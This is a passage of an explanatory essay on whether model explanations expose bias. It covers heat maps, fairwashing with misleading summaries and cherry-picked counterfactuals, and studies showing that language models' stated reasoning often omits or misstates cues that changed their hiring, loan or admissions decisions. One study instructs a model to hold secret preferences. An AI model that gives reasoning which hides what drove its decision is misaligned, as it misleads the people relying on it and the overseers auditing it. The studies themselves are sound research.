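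The swap matters because a heat map can be ambiguous. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found highlights on the lungs, but also on heart-monitor wires and written annotations. It described the wires and annotations only as possible shortcuts. Background knowledge helps too. The developers in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* saw a heat map that highlighted the letter R and could think of several reasons why the letter might predict COVID-19. For example, COVID-19 patients often lie face down, which affects where it is practical to put the letter.

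A model can use race or sex as a shortcut in the same way as these cues, which are not in themselves biases against a group. DeGrave and colleagues found that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even at new hospitals. If more men than women in the training data had COVID-19, a model could raise its risk estimates for men, and a test at another hospital with the same imbalance would not reveal this shortcut. A heat map probably wouldn't either, because sex affects much of the image and doesn't add a visible mark such as a stray letter.

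### What happens when nobody knows the cue?

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a false cue, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. They planted the cues themselves, so they knew what a good explanation should show.

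They used photographs of dogs, knee X-rays, and hand X-rays from which a model estimates a child's stage of development. In each set, they added a cue to all the training images of one class, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray of a child before puberty. The other cues were a striped pattern and a slight, hard-to-see blur of the background. They then added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% switched to the class with the cue, they counted the model as reliant on it. They counted a model as clean if fewer than 10% switched for each cue.

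The first explanations they tested were heat maps, made by four methods. They scored how similar two maps looked, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the range of scores across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Heat maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant model on images with the cue, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
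| Reliant and clean models, on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Reliant and clean models, on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A high score is good in the first row and bad in the other two. In the first row, the maps found the tag when it was in the image but largely missed the blur. The second row represents a developer who doesn't know about the cue and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, so the two models' maps did look different. But a developer normally has only one model and no clean copy to compare it with, so the difference helps only if something in the map looks wrong.

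The third row concerns false alarms. Maps for clean models often highlighted the tag too, although it had almost no effect on those models' decisions. On the dog photographs, maps from a plain gradient method matched the ideal tag-only map slightly better for clean models (0.76) than for models that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

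The second kind of explanation was concept activation. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method measures how sensitive the model's score for a class is to its internal representation of that concept. The method detected the tag and the stripe but not the blur, and gave fewer false alarms than heat maps. However, the user has to think to test for a tag. When users tested only medical concepts, such as particular joints of the hand, the results did not differ significantly between reliant and clean models.

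The third kind ranked the training images by their influence on an output. If a model relied on the cue, the most influential training images for an image with the cue tended to have it too. This worked even for the blur, but the user has to choose an image with the cue and notice what the influential training images have in common with it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Only some participants learned beforehand that the classifier might rely on false cues. The table gives the median answers.

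| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People tended to reject the reliant model only if they had received the warning and saw concept scores. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores made people less keen on it, but moved the median only to the middle of the scale.

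### Information that people cannot see

These results date from 2022 and cover three kinds of explanation for image classifiers. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, using a machine instead of a person to read the explanations.

For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), researchers trained 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type, labelled as reliant or clean, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The score is the share it got right, so guessing would give 50%. The table gives the range of scores across the three cues for two sets of simple computer-generated shapes.

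| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

With heat maps of the 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even for images that did not contain the cue and came from an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see nothing unusual in these maps.

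The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person would notice the cue, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanation contained any trace of it. The classifier used by Cardozo and colleagues had learned from 140 labelled models built around the same cue. A developer who could assemble such a collection would already suspect the cue, and could test for it more easily by adding it to some images and checking whether the output changed. Simple shapes are also much easier to analyse than X-rays.

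Other researchers have tried to detect such problems automatically. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in the training data of a model that recognizes emotions in speech. Its explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper argues that this would reveal the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. But the researchers already knew about the coughs, and Adebayo and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a developer who didn't know would notice the problem.

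Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, present software that finds the cues a classifier relies on without anyone having to guess them in advance. It extracts the stretches of sound that explain the classifier's decisions, has several AI models describe them in words, and uses a language model to identify what recurs in the descriptions. It found, for example, that a classifier was using laughter to detect applause. Someone still has to decide whether a cue is fair, which is not obvious in this case because laughter and applause often occur together.

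### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

If an explanation does reveal that a model relies on a protected attribute such as sex, developers can delete that input and retrain the model, but the retrained model may rely on proxies instead, as the lender's model relied on zone.

Suppose managers at a company rated women 10 points lower than equally good men. A developer trains a model on these ratings to score applicants, and the model learns to subtract 10 points for women. The developer then deletes sex from the inputs. But the records cover equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men have taken a career break. These breaks have no effect on how well people work.

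Since 80% of the people who took a break are women, the ratings of those people are 8 points too low on average. The ratings of people who took no break are 2 points too low. The retrained model reproduces these averages, so the average penalties are:

- Women: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 points
- Men: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 points

Deleting sex from the inputs has reduced the gap from 10 points to 3.6, but men who took a career break now unfairly lose 8 points, although no manager marked them down. Each further input that helps to predict sex will bring the gap closer to 10 again.

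The developer could look for proxies and delete those too, but proxies can be hard to find when inputs are correlated. One common method, permutation importance, shuffles an input's values between people and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Baker and Xiang (*Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, 2023) regard explainability as the foundation of fairness in AI, but warn that this method can mislead when two inputs are highly correlated. Shuffling one may have little effect because the model still has the other, so both can look unimportant.

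Sometimes developers have no single input to delete. Deasy and colleagues did not deliberately give their model any demographic information, but hospital staff often record it in a patient's chart soon after admission, and the model used the whole chart. An X-ray has no entry for sex, but a network can predict it from the image.

### Training a model not to rely on chosen inputs

Apart from editing a finished model's internals, the main alternative to deletion is to change how the model learns. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error. Explanation-guided training adds a penalty for relying on inputs that the developer has chosen:

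total loss = prediction error + α × attribution to the chosen inputs

At each step, the software calculates the attributions and the error, then adjusts the model to reduce the sum of the error and the penalty. α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is too small, the model barely changes, and if it is too large, the model may lose accuracy. The software also has to work out how a small change to the model would change the attributions, which is difficult for some methods, including KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP.

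For images, the developer can mark regions that should not affect the prediction, such as the corner with the hospital tag. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that, on three datasets with strong false cues, models trained with the correct reasons did better on clean test data than the alternatives. The developer can also add counterfactual examples to the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the answer.

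*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several of these methods on image classifiers, using little training data and very strong false cues. The methods based on explanations generally worked better than the others, and adding counterfactual examples was the most consistently effective. But most of the methods needed labels showing which images contained the cue. Software that sorts heat maps into clusters can supply these labels, but it performed poorly when the cues were complex or when few images broke the usual pattern. The shortage of such images also made it hard to tell which version of a corrected model was best. Developers will probably have the same difficulty with a minority group for which they have few records.

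### Detecting biased decisions about hate speech

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of models that label online comments as toxic or not. They asked whether explanations identify biased predictions, help to choose the fairest of several models, and reduce bias when used in training.

The study tested five language models on two collections of comments that mention race, gender or religion, excluding comments that refer to a group with a slur. It trained two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task and asked three newer ones, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for an answer without training them. For each comment, it ran a paired-input test, replacing the words for one group with words for another and recording how much the model's probability changed. The study calls the result individual unfairness, but "swap score"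 is a simpler name.

For the first question, they measured how strongly the attribution to the group words correlated with the swap score. They tried 16 variants of explanation methods, five of which are in the table. The figures are for comments about race, and a perfect correlation would be 1.

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: remove the word and measure the change, ignoring its direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
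| Attention: how much the model draws on the word | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average, so that positive and negative parts cancel | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The choice of method matters. Even the best correlation for Qwen3-4B, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in swap scores. Wang and colleagues got a better result with a cruder test, in which they flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the largest gradients on group words. The average swap score was 5.02 percentage points in that half and 0.09 in the other. The correlations may be weaker partly because the researchers calculated them separately for each group and each answer. The flags also worked much better than asking Qwen3-4B whether bias had influenced its answer. The reply was yes for only 86 of 4,000 predictions, and those had lower swap scores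 than the rest.

Being more faithful to the model did not make a method better at finding bias. Wang and colleagues masked the words that each method rated most important and measured how much BERT's prediction changed. DecompX did best on this test, but its correlation with the swap score was only 0.40. Occlusion without direction was among the worst, yet it had the highest correlation. A method's word ratings can be accurate for a comment overall and still be wrong for the few words that refer to a group.

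It is also unclear why a developer would use explanations for this. Anyone who has the list of group words can run the swap itself, and Wang and colleagues used that swap as the standard for judging the explanations. Attributions might still be useful where a swap would produce nonsense, as it can in a comment about a particular historical event.

In the study's small human audit, annotators looked at 48 predictions about comments on race, half from BERT and half from Qwen3-4B, and rated from 1 to 5 how much each seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated best with the swap score when they saw explanations from occlusion without direction (0.43) or attention (0.40). The correlation was 0.25 for KernelSHAP and only 0.12 for a variant of the gradient, the method that annotators found easiest to interpret.

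These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 48 comments. In a sample that small, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.6. The annotators also never rated bias without an explanation, so the audit does not measure how much the explanations helped.

### Choosing a fairer model and training one

For the second question, Wang and colleagues took several versions of each model, most of which included some attempt to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average attribution to group words on a few hundred comments, and checked the ranking against swap scores on a separate test set. No explanation method matched the simpler approach of ranking the versions by their swap scores on the first set of comments. For the newer models, that approach put the versions in the right order. Explanations may have done worse because attempts to reduce bias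 can also change the attributions, which makes them hard to compare between versions.

Neither approach could predict which version would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy or error rates. Treating individual comments consistently does not guarantee equal error rates across groups, or vice versa.

For the third question, Wang and colleagues trained models with a penalty on attributions to group words. This consistently reduced the gap in false negative rates (the share of toxic comments that the model misses), but other gaps sometimes grew. The table shows the results for BERT and race with one version of integrated gradients, in percentage points. For each measure, they chose the penalty strength that best balanced accuracy and that measure on a separate set of comments.

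| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Swap score | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The model's overall accuracy fell by at most one point, from 79% to 78%. With the penalty, the model missed toxic comments about Black and white people at more similar rates, but the rates at which it wrongly flagged harmless comments about the two groups moved further apart. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm.

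Combining the penalty with other methods, such as adding copies of the training comments with the group words swapped, in some cases cut the swap score for race almost to zero. But Wang and colleagues report only the swap score for these combinations, and that score can fall without the gaps between groups shrinking. Adding swapped copies without the penalty cut BERT's swap score for race from 3.2 to 0.5, but the gap in false negative rates rose from 10 points to 18. A model can ignore every word on the list and still respond to dialect or subject matter associated with a group.

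The penalty can also make explanations less useful for checking the result. After training, attention-based explanations became much worse at identifying biased predictions, especially when the penalty was also based on attention. Occlusion-based explanations were largely unaffected. A developer who penalizes one kind of explanation should therefore check the model with another kind, or use the swap test and measure the group gaps.

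## Can an explanation make a biased model look fair?

Developers looking for faults in their own models want accurate explanations, but a bank that has to justify its refusals to a regulator may not. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the title word to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

A company whose customers complain of unfair decisions and demand an explanation could keep its model secret and show an auditor a summary instead. The summary is a much simpler model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates the original. Many summaries may imitate a complicated model about equally well, so the company can pick the one that looks fairest.

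### How a summary can hide a gap

Suppose 500 people in group A and 500 in group B apply for a loan, and half of each group earns over £30,000. The lender's model approves everyone above that income except 50 members of group B, who live in a postcode where many past borrowers defaulted. The lender summarizes the model as a single rule that approves anyone who earns over £30,000.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
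|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Approved by the model | 250 (50%) | 200 (40%) | 450 (45%) |
| Approved by the summary | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) | 500 (50%) |
| Model and summary agree | 500 (100%) | 450 (90%) | 950 (95%) |

The summary matches the model's decisions for 95% of applicants but shows no gap in approval rates. All 50 of its errors concern people the model refused because of their postcode, who are the applicants with the best grounds for complaint.

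Each disagreement between model and summary changes the number of approvals in one group by one, which affects the approval rate more if the group is small. The largest gap in approval rates that a summary can hide is therefore

(1 − fidelity) ÷ (smaller group's share of applicants)

In the example, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10 percentage points. A fidelity of 99% would reduce it to 2 points. But if group B made up only a tenth of the applicants, a summary with that fidelity could still hide a gap of 10 points, so high overall fidelity protects small minorities least.

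### Fairwashing on real records

In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues searched for short rule lists that agreed with a model but showed less than half its gap between groups. Their first model used American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and it gave that prediction to men and women at rates 13 percentage points apart. The best rule list agreed with the model for 91% of people and showed a gap of 6 points. For a second model, which used the COMPAS records, the gap between racial groups was 17 points in the model and 8 in the rule list, but the two agreed for only 75% of people, which ought to make an auditor suspicious.

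Making the model look fair was easier when the researchers explained one decision at a time. They took 2,634 women who had received the census model's unfavourable prediction, all from parts of the data where the model treated men and women differently. For every woman, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction and showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the exercise with four datasets, several kinds of model and four measures of fairness. The table gives how faithful a logistic regression could be to the model it was explaining while showing less than half of that model's unfairness, whichever measure they used.

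| Records | Groups compared | Model's gap in positive predictions | Fidelity of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US census | Women and men | 16–17 points | Over 92% |
| Response to a Portuguese bank's marketing | People aged 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | Over 96% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | Black and white people | 24–28 points | Over 81% |
| Credit card default, Taiwan | Women and men | 2–3 points | Over 90% |

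The last row is weak evidence because the model's gap was already very small. In the other rows, the misleading summaries had only slightly lower fidelity than summaries made without trying to make the model look fair, so an auditor could not have used fidelity to identify the misleading ones.

The 2021 experiments suggest that testing a misleading summary on new people will usually not expose it. Fidelity and apparent fairness were usually about the same on records that had not been used to make the summaries. In the 2019 experiments, fidelity had dropped slightly on new people, which gave some hope that such a test would work. Summaries also often matched the decisions of other models. One that agreed with a neural network for 95% of people in the census records agreed with three other kinds of model for 93% to 95%, probably because models trained on the same records make mostly the same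 decisions. A company could therefore replace its model and keep its misleading summary.

Because fidelity is a poor warning sign, Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring the risk of fairwashing directly. An auditor chooses a minimum fidelity and a type of summary, such as logistic regression, then finds the smallest gap shown by any summary that meets both conditions. If this is far below the model's own gap, the risk is high. If every sufficiently faithful summary shows nearly the full gap, fairwashing will fail. By this measure, the risk was higher for the census records than for the COMPAS records. An auditor can use the measure to judge how much of a model's bias a company could hide, but not whether the company has hidden any.

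Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, are more optimistic about catching companies that use misleading summaries to make a biased model look fair. Their test compares the kinds of error a summary makes in each group. In the loan example, the summary turns 50 of the model's 300 refusals in group B (17%) into approvals, but none of its 250 refusals in group A. On three sets of records, such differences were much larger for deliberately misleading summaries than for honest ones. The gaps still exceeded 10 percentage points when the researchers played a company that knew about the test and tried to pass it.

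Although this test can detect a misleading summary, it can't establish why a company chose it. The lender's income rule would look suspicious even if the lender had chosen it only because it was short. The test also requires the model's real decisions and each person's group, and anyone who has that data for a representative set of applicants can compare the groups' approval rates directly.

Summaries are one weak point, and deliberate manipulation is another. Popoola and Sheppard cite research in which people got LIME and SHAP to make discriminatory models look fair.

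### True explanations that leave something out

A lender can fairwash a model using only true statements. Suppose it requires an income of £30,000 in most postcodes and £35,000 in a few. It refuses an applicant who earns £32,000 and lives in one of those few. She would have got the loan if she had earned £3,000 more or lived in a postcode with the lower threshold. The lender tells her only about the income. This is true, and she may find it useful, but it gives her no reason to suspect that her postcode counted against her. Programs that generate counterfactual explanations often produce different ones for the same decision, so a lender usually has several true explanations to choose from.

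Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider withheld one that was better by its own ranking rule. In their example, a lender says it prefers explanations that change as few inputs as possible. It tells a woman who was refused a loan that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, although changing only her gender would have got the loan approved.

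This definition does not cover the whole problem. The applicant with £32,000 could have succeeded by changing either income or postcode alone, so the two explanations tie under the lender's rule, and giving only the income explanation does not count as cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues advise being suspicious of a ranking rule that produces many ties.

The researchers examined what an auditor could detect with three levels of access. With full access, the auditor has the data, the code, the ranking rule and the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices), and can rerun the whole procedure. The researchers tested this by acting as a provider that avoided any explanation involving sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider claimed to give the explanation closest to each person's actual details, checking ten people exposed the false claim. When it claimed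 to give the explanation with the fewest changes, checking ten people revealed nothing wrong, and checking 100 revealed only eight for whom a better explanation existed.

A perfect rerun can establish that the stated procedure produces the explanation, but not that the provider chose the procedure before seeing the results. A provider may have tried several ranking rules and disclosed only the one that favoured its preferred explanation.

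Partial access makes the auditor's job harder because the auditor may not know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran the same counterfactual program with many different seeds, each time on the same 500 people. They compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any input and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run gave explanations with fewer changes on average, so the evasive explanations were better by a common standard of quality. This can happen because the program stops at the first set of changes that works, and a narrower search can steer it away from pointless changes.

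At the third level, the auditor has only the explanations. The researchers prove that cherry-picking is then undetectable without restrictions on the model, the method or the ranking rule, because any explanation could have come from some combination of the three. Detection becomes possible if the provider claims to use a simple model. For example, a set of explanations might imply that men need an income above €50,000 and women need one below it. No linear model behaves like that, so a provider claiming to use one must have misdescribed something, though few providers are likely to make such an obvious mistake.

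### Misleading explanations without bad intent

An honest summary can also make a model look fairer than it is. Shamsabadi and colleagues analysed a summary whose errors are equally common in both groups. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the summary also approves, and F the share of the model's refusals that it wrongly approves. If T and F are the same in both groups, then

gap shown by the summary = (T − F) × the model's gap

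The summary's approval rate in each group includes both its correct and its wrong approvals, and the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. Suppose the model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B. In both groups, the summary approves 90% of the people the model approves (T = 0.9) and 10% of the people the model rejects (F = 0.1). The summary then approves 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 50% = 50% of group A and 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42% of group B. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8 without anyone intending it.

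Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the model itself is unfair. This goes a little too far, because if errors are more common in one group than the other, a summary can also exaggerate the gap. They set this case aside because no dishonest company would want it. But an auditor who receives an imperfect summary can't tell from the summary alone whether it understates or exaggerates the gap.

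In practice, errors often differ between groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity by group in four datasets, using standard explanation methods without trying to mislead. They also proved that the gap a summary shows differs from the model's real gap by the difference between the groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the loan example, the average error is 0 in group A and 50/500, or 0.1, in group B, which accounts for the missing 10 points.

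The table gives both differences, in percentage points, for explanations of neural networks. For the bar exam, which covers five racial groups, the figures are averages over all pairs of groups.

| Prediction | Groups | LIME: fidelity | LIME: average error | Small decision tree: fidelity | Small decision tree: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Sex | 20.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
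| Passing the bar exam | Race | 12.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Reoffending | Race | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

An explanation method can do badly on one of these measures and well on the other. On the income records, LIME's explanations matched the model much less often for one sex, so many people of that sex would have received an explanation that did not fit their own prediction. Yet the explanations barely distorted the overall gap between the sexes. Checking that fidelity is equal across groups is also not enough, because a summary can pass that check and still hide the gap completely. If a summary of the lender's model wrongly refused 25 people in group A and wrongly approved 25 in group B, its fidelity would be 95% in both groups, but it would approve 45% of each.

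In the bar exam records, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below its fidelity for all students. In the other tests, the worst-served group was not always the smallest. SHAP's fidelity did not differ between groups when it used every input, because its values always add up to the model's output. Differences appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to make an explanation readable.

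Balagopalan and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the differences in fidelity between groups, with mixed results. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's linear models got wrong reduced the differences on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups before fitting the decision tree mostly didn't help, and in one case made the difference considerably larger. Making the original model fairer cut the tree's difference in fidelity on the bar exam data from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the difference grew slightly on another measure of fidelity, which compares how the tree and the model rank students.

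To see how such differences might affect decisions, they simulated an admissions officer who relies on predictions and explanations to choose law students. Larger differences in fidelity between men and women led to larger differences in how often the officer decided correctly. They estimate that this could mean over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. However, they took the officer's responses to explanations from experiments on a different task, so the figure is only illustrative.

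### Would independent control solve the problem?

One might object that most of these failures are reasons to distrust explanations the provider controls, not explanations in general. A lender that chooses its own summary has a reason to choose a flattering one, as would a company that audited its own accounts. Perhaps an independent auditor should produce the explanations, or a regulator should set the method in advance.

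Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, similarly distinguish debugging from disputes. When a developer is debugging a model, the people who produce and receive the explanation both want it to be accurate, and post-hoc methods can help. In a dispute between a bank and a customer it has refused, their interests conflict, and the bank gains from an explanation that nobody can contest. Bordt and colleagues regard post-hoc explanations of single decisions as pointless or even harmful in such disputes.

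Independent control would help against cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators set the method, the ranking rule and the seeds for each sector, which would leave a lender much less to choose from. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) gives a further reason for independence by proving that an auditor cannot detect fairwashing from a single source of data that the audited company controls. A second, trusted source makes detection possible even if that source is imperfect, although the chance of success depends on its quality.

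But independence doesn't make an explanation accurate. An honest auditor who wanted the shortest summary with 95% fidelity could arrive at the same income rule as a dishonest lender, and the researchers who found large differences in fidelity between groups weren't trying to hide bias. An auditor also wouldn't know which explanation to produce, because methods often give different answers about whether income or postcode mattered more. A regulator that fixed the method would stop lenders from choosing whichever one made their model look fairest, but its own choice would still be partly arbitrary, and the lender would still control the model.

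An auditor with enough access to check an explanation usually doesn't need it. Bordt and colleagues say that such an auditor can at best confirm that the explanation is consistent with the decision, and would do better to test the decisions themselves. In the first loan example, counting approvals reveals the 10-point gap that the summary hides. In the second, rerunning the model with a different postcode reveals what the lender left out. If a regulator wants to leave lenders no discretion over explanations, the only solution Bordt and colleagues see is to forbid models too complicated to read. With a readable model, the auditor would see the postcode rule directly, but not who lives in each postcode.

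## Do a language model's stated reasons or inner workings reveal its biases?

Unlike most credit-scoring models, language models can give reasons in plain English. An employer can enter a CV, ask whether to interview the candidate, and get a paragraph of reasoning followed by "yes" or "no". This reasoning may leave out factors that influenced the answer, even though it reads like a recruiter's account of a decision.

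A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on all the text before it. When the model writes "yes" or "no", that text includes both its reasoning and the CV with the candidate's name at the top. The name can affect the answer directly. It can also affect how the reasoning describes the facts, so that the same gap in employment is described as a risk for one candidate and a sensible break for another. Both effects can occur without the reasoning mentioning the name. Developers mostly train models to write plausible text, give answers that people rate highly and solve problems correctly, and a model can do all three without reporting what influenced it.

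### Early evidence from planted hints

Researchers first showed in 2023 that a language model's stated reasons can omit something that influenced its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how Turpin and colleagues added cues to test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their stated reasoning. Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it. The results varied widely between tasks, and more capable models often relied less on their written reasoning.

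Newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, do better on average but differ greatly. Young tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint added. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests of the same kind found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

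A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the long reasoning that these models write before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers. A recruiter who reads only the answer will therefore miss much of what a developer could find. Neither figure measures how often the reasoning would mention race, because a hint is a conspicuous part of a question, whereas a name on a CV is a small detail that may change only a few decisions in a hundred.

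### Searching for the traits that reasoning leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built software that looks for such omissions in hiring, lending and university admissions. Earlier studies tested traits that researchers had chosen in advance, usually race and sex. This software proposes the traits itself:

1. It sorts the applications into ten clusters and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes traits that might affect a decision, without seeing any decisions.
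2. For each trait, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the trait and one that removes or weakens it. Another model discards traits whose two versions also differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the proposals.
3. The model under test decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites a trait as a reason more than 30% of the time, the software drops the trait, because the model already discloses it.
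4. The model under test decides on both versions of about 200 applications, then on larger and larger samples. A statistical test checks whether one version does better.
5. The software reads the reasoning for the pairs that received different decisions. If more than 30% of these cite the trait, it drops the trait.

Whatever remains counts as an "unverbalized bias". Repeating a detail from the application does not count as citing it, but dismissing it as "not a factor" does.

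The test in step 4 is McNemar's, which ignores every pair that received the same decision twice. If b of the other pairs favour one version and c favour the other, a common form of the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone pushes this statistic above 3.84 about one time in 20. Suppose a trait changes 100 decisions out of 2,500. A split of 60 to 40 gives 3.6, which chance could easily produce, and 65 to 35 gives 8.4. But testing 50 traits at the one-in-20 level would produce two or three false alarms on average, so the software divides the permitted error rate by the number of traits. With 50 traits, the statistic has to reach about 10.8, which takes a split of 67 to 33. The gap in acceptance rates would then be 34 out of 2,500, or 1.4 percentage points.

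Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it treated the same ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan and as outweighed by good credit when it approved it. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

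The study tested seven models on 1,336 CVs for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table gives the gaps in acceptance rates that passed every step. Where the software tested a trait in several ways, the range includes all of them.

| Task | Trait that helped | Models affected | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Being female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
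| Hiring | Being Black, or having a name that suggests it | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Speaking Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Being female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Being from an ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Belonging to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Being female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Being from an ethnic minority | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

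The rows on language show the benefit of not choosing traits in advance. Someone auditing a lender for racial bias might well not think to test whether formal writing helps an applicant, although it could easily be a proxy for education or national origin. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions and leave the user to judge whether the effect is unfair. Speaking Spanish, for example, might be a good reason to interview someone for some jobs, but this job description did not mention languages.

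To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour 20 traits, either openly or in secret. The software detected 85% of the secret preferences and correctly excluded all the open ones. It is less reliable for small effects, and a third of the biases it reported have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. It can also find only biases that involve traits a language model proposes.

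The results for Grok 4.1 Fast show why disclosure is a poor substitute for fairness. Its reasoning mentioned one race-related trait in 67.5% of the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and the software found no unverbalized bias in Grok's admissions decisions. But the filter removes any trait that the reasoning cites, whether or not it affects the decision. On loans, Grok's reasoning contained statements that applicants' demographics were irrelevant. If such a trait affected the decision anyway, the filter would still treat it as disclosed, and the reasoning would falsely assure readers that the trait didn't matter rather than just leaving it out.

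Long reasoning did not obviously reduce the number of unverbalized biases. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, had as many in lending as a similar model without that training. In all these tests, researchers found the bias by comparing paired applications, and the stated reasoning showed only whether the model had mentioned it.

### Finding and editing a direction for race

Developers can also look at a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Each list describes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that text about women tends to lie further along a certain direction than similar text about men.

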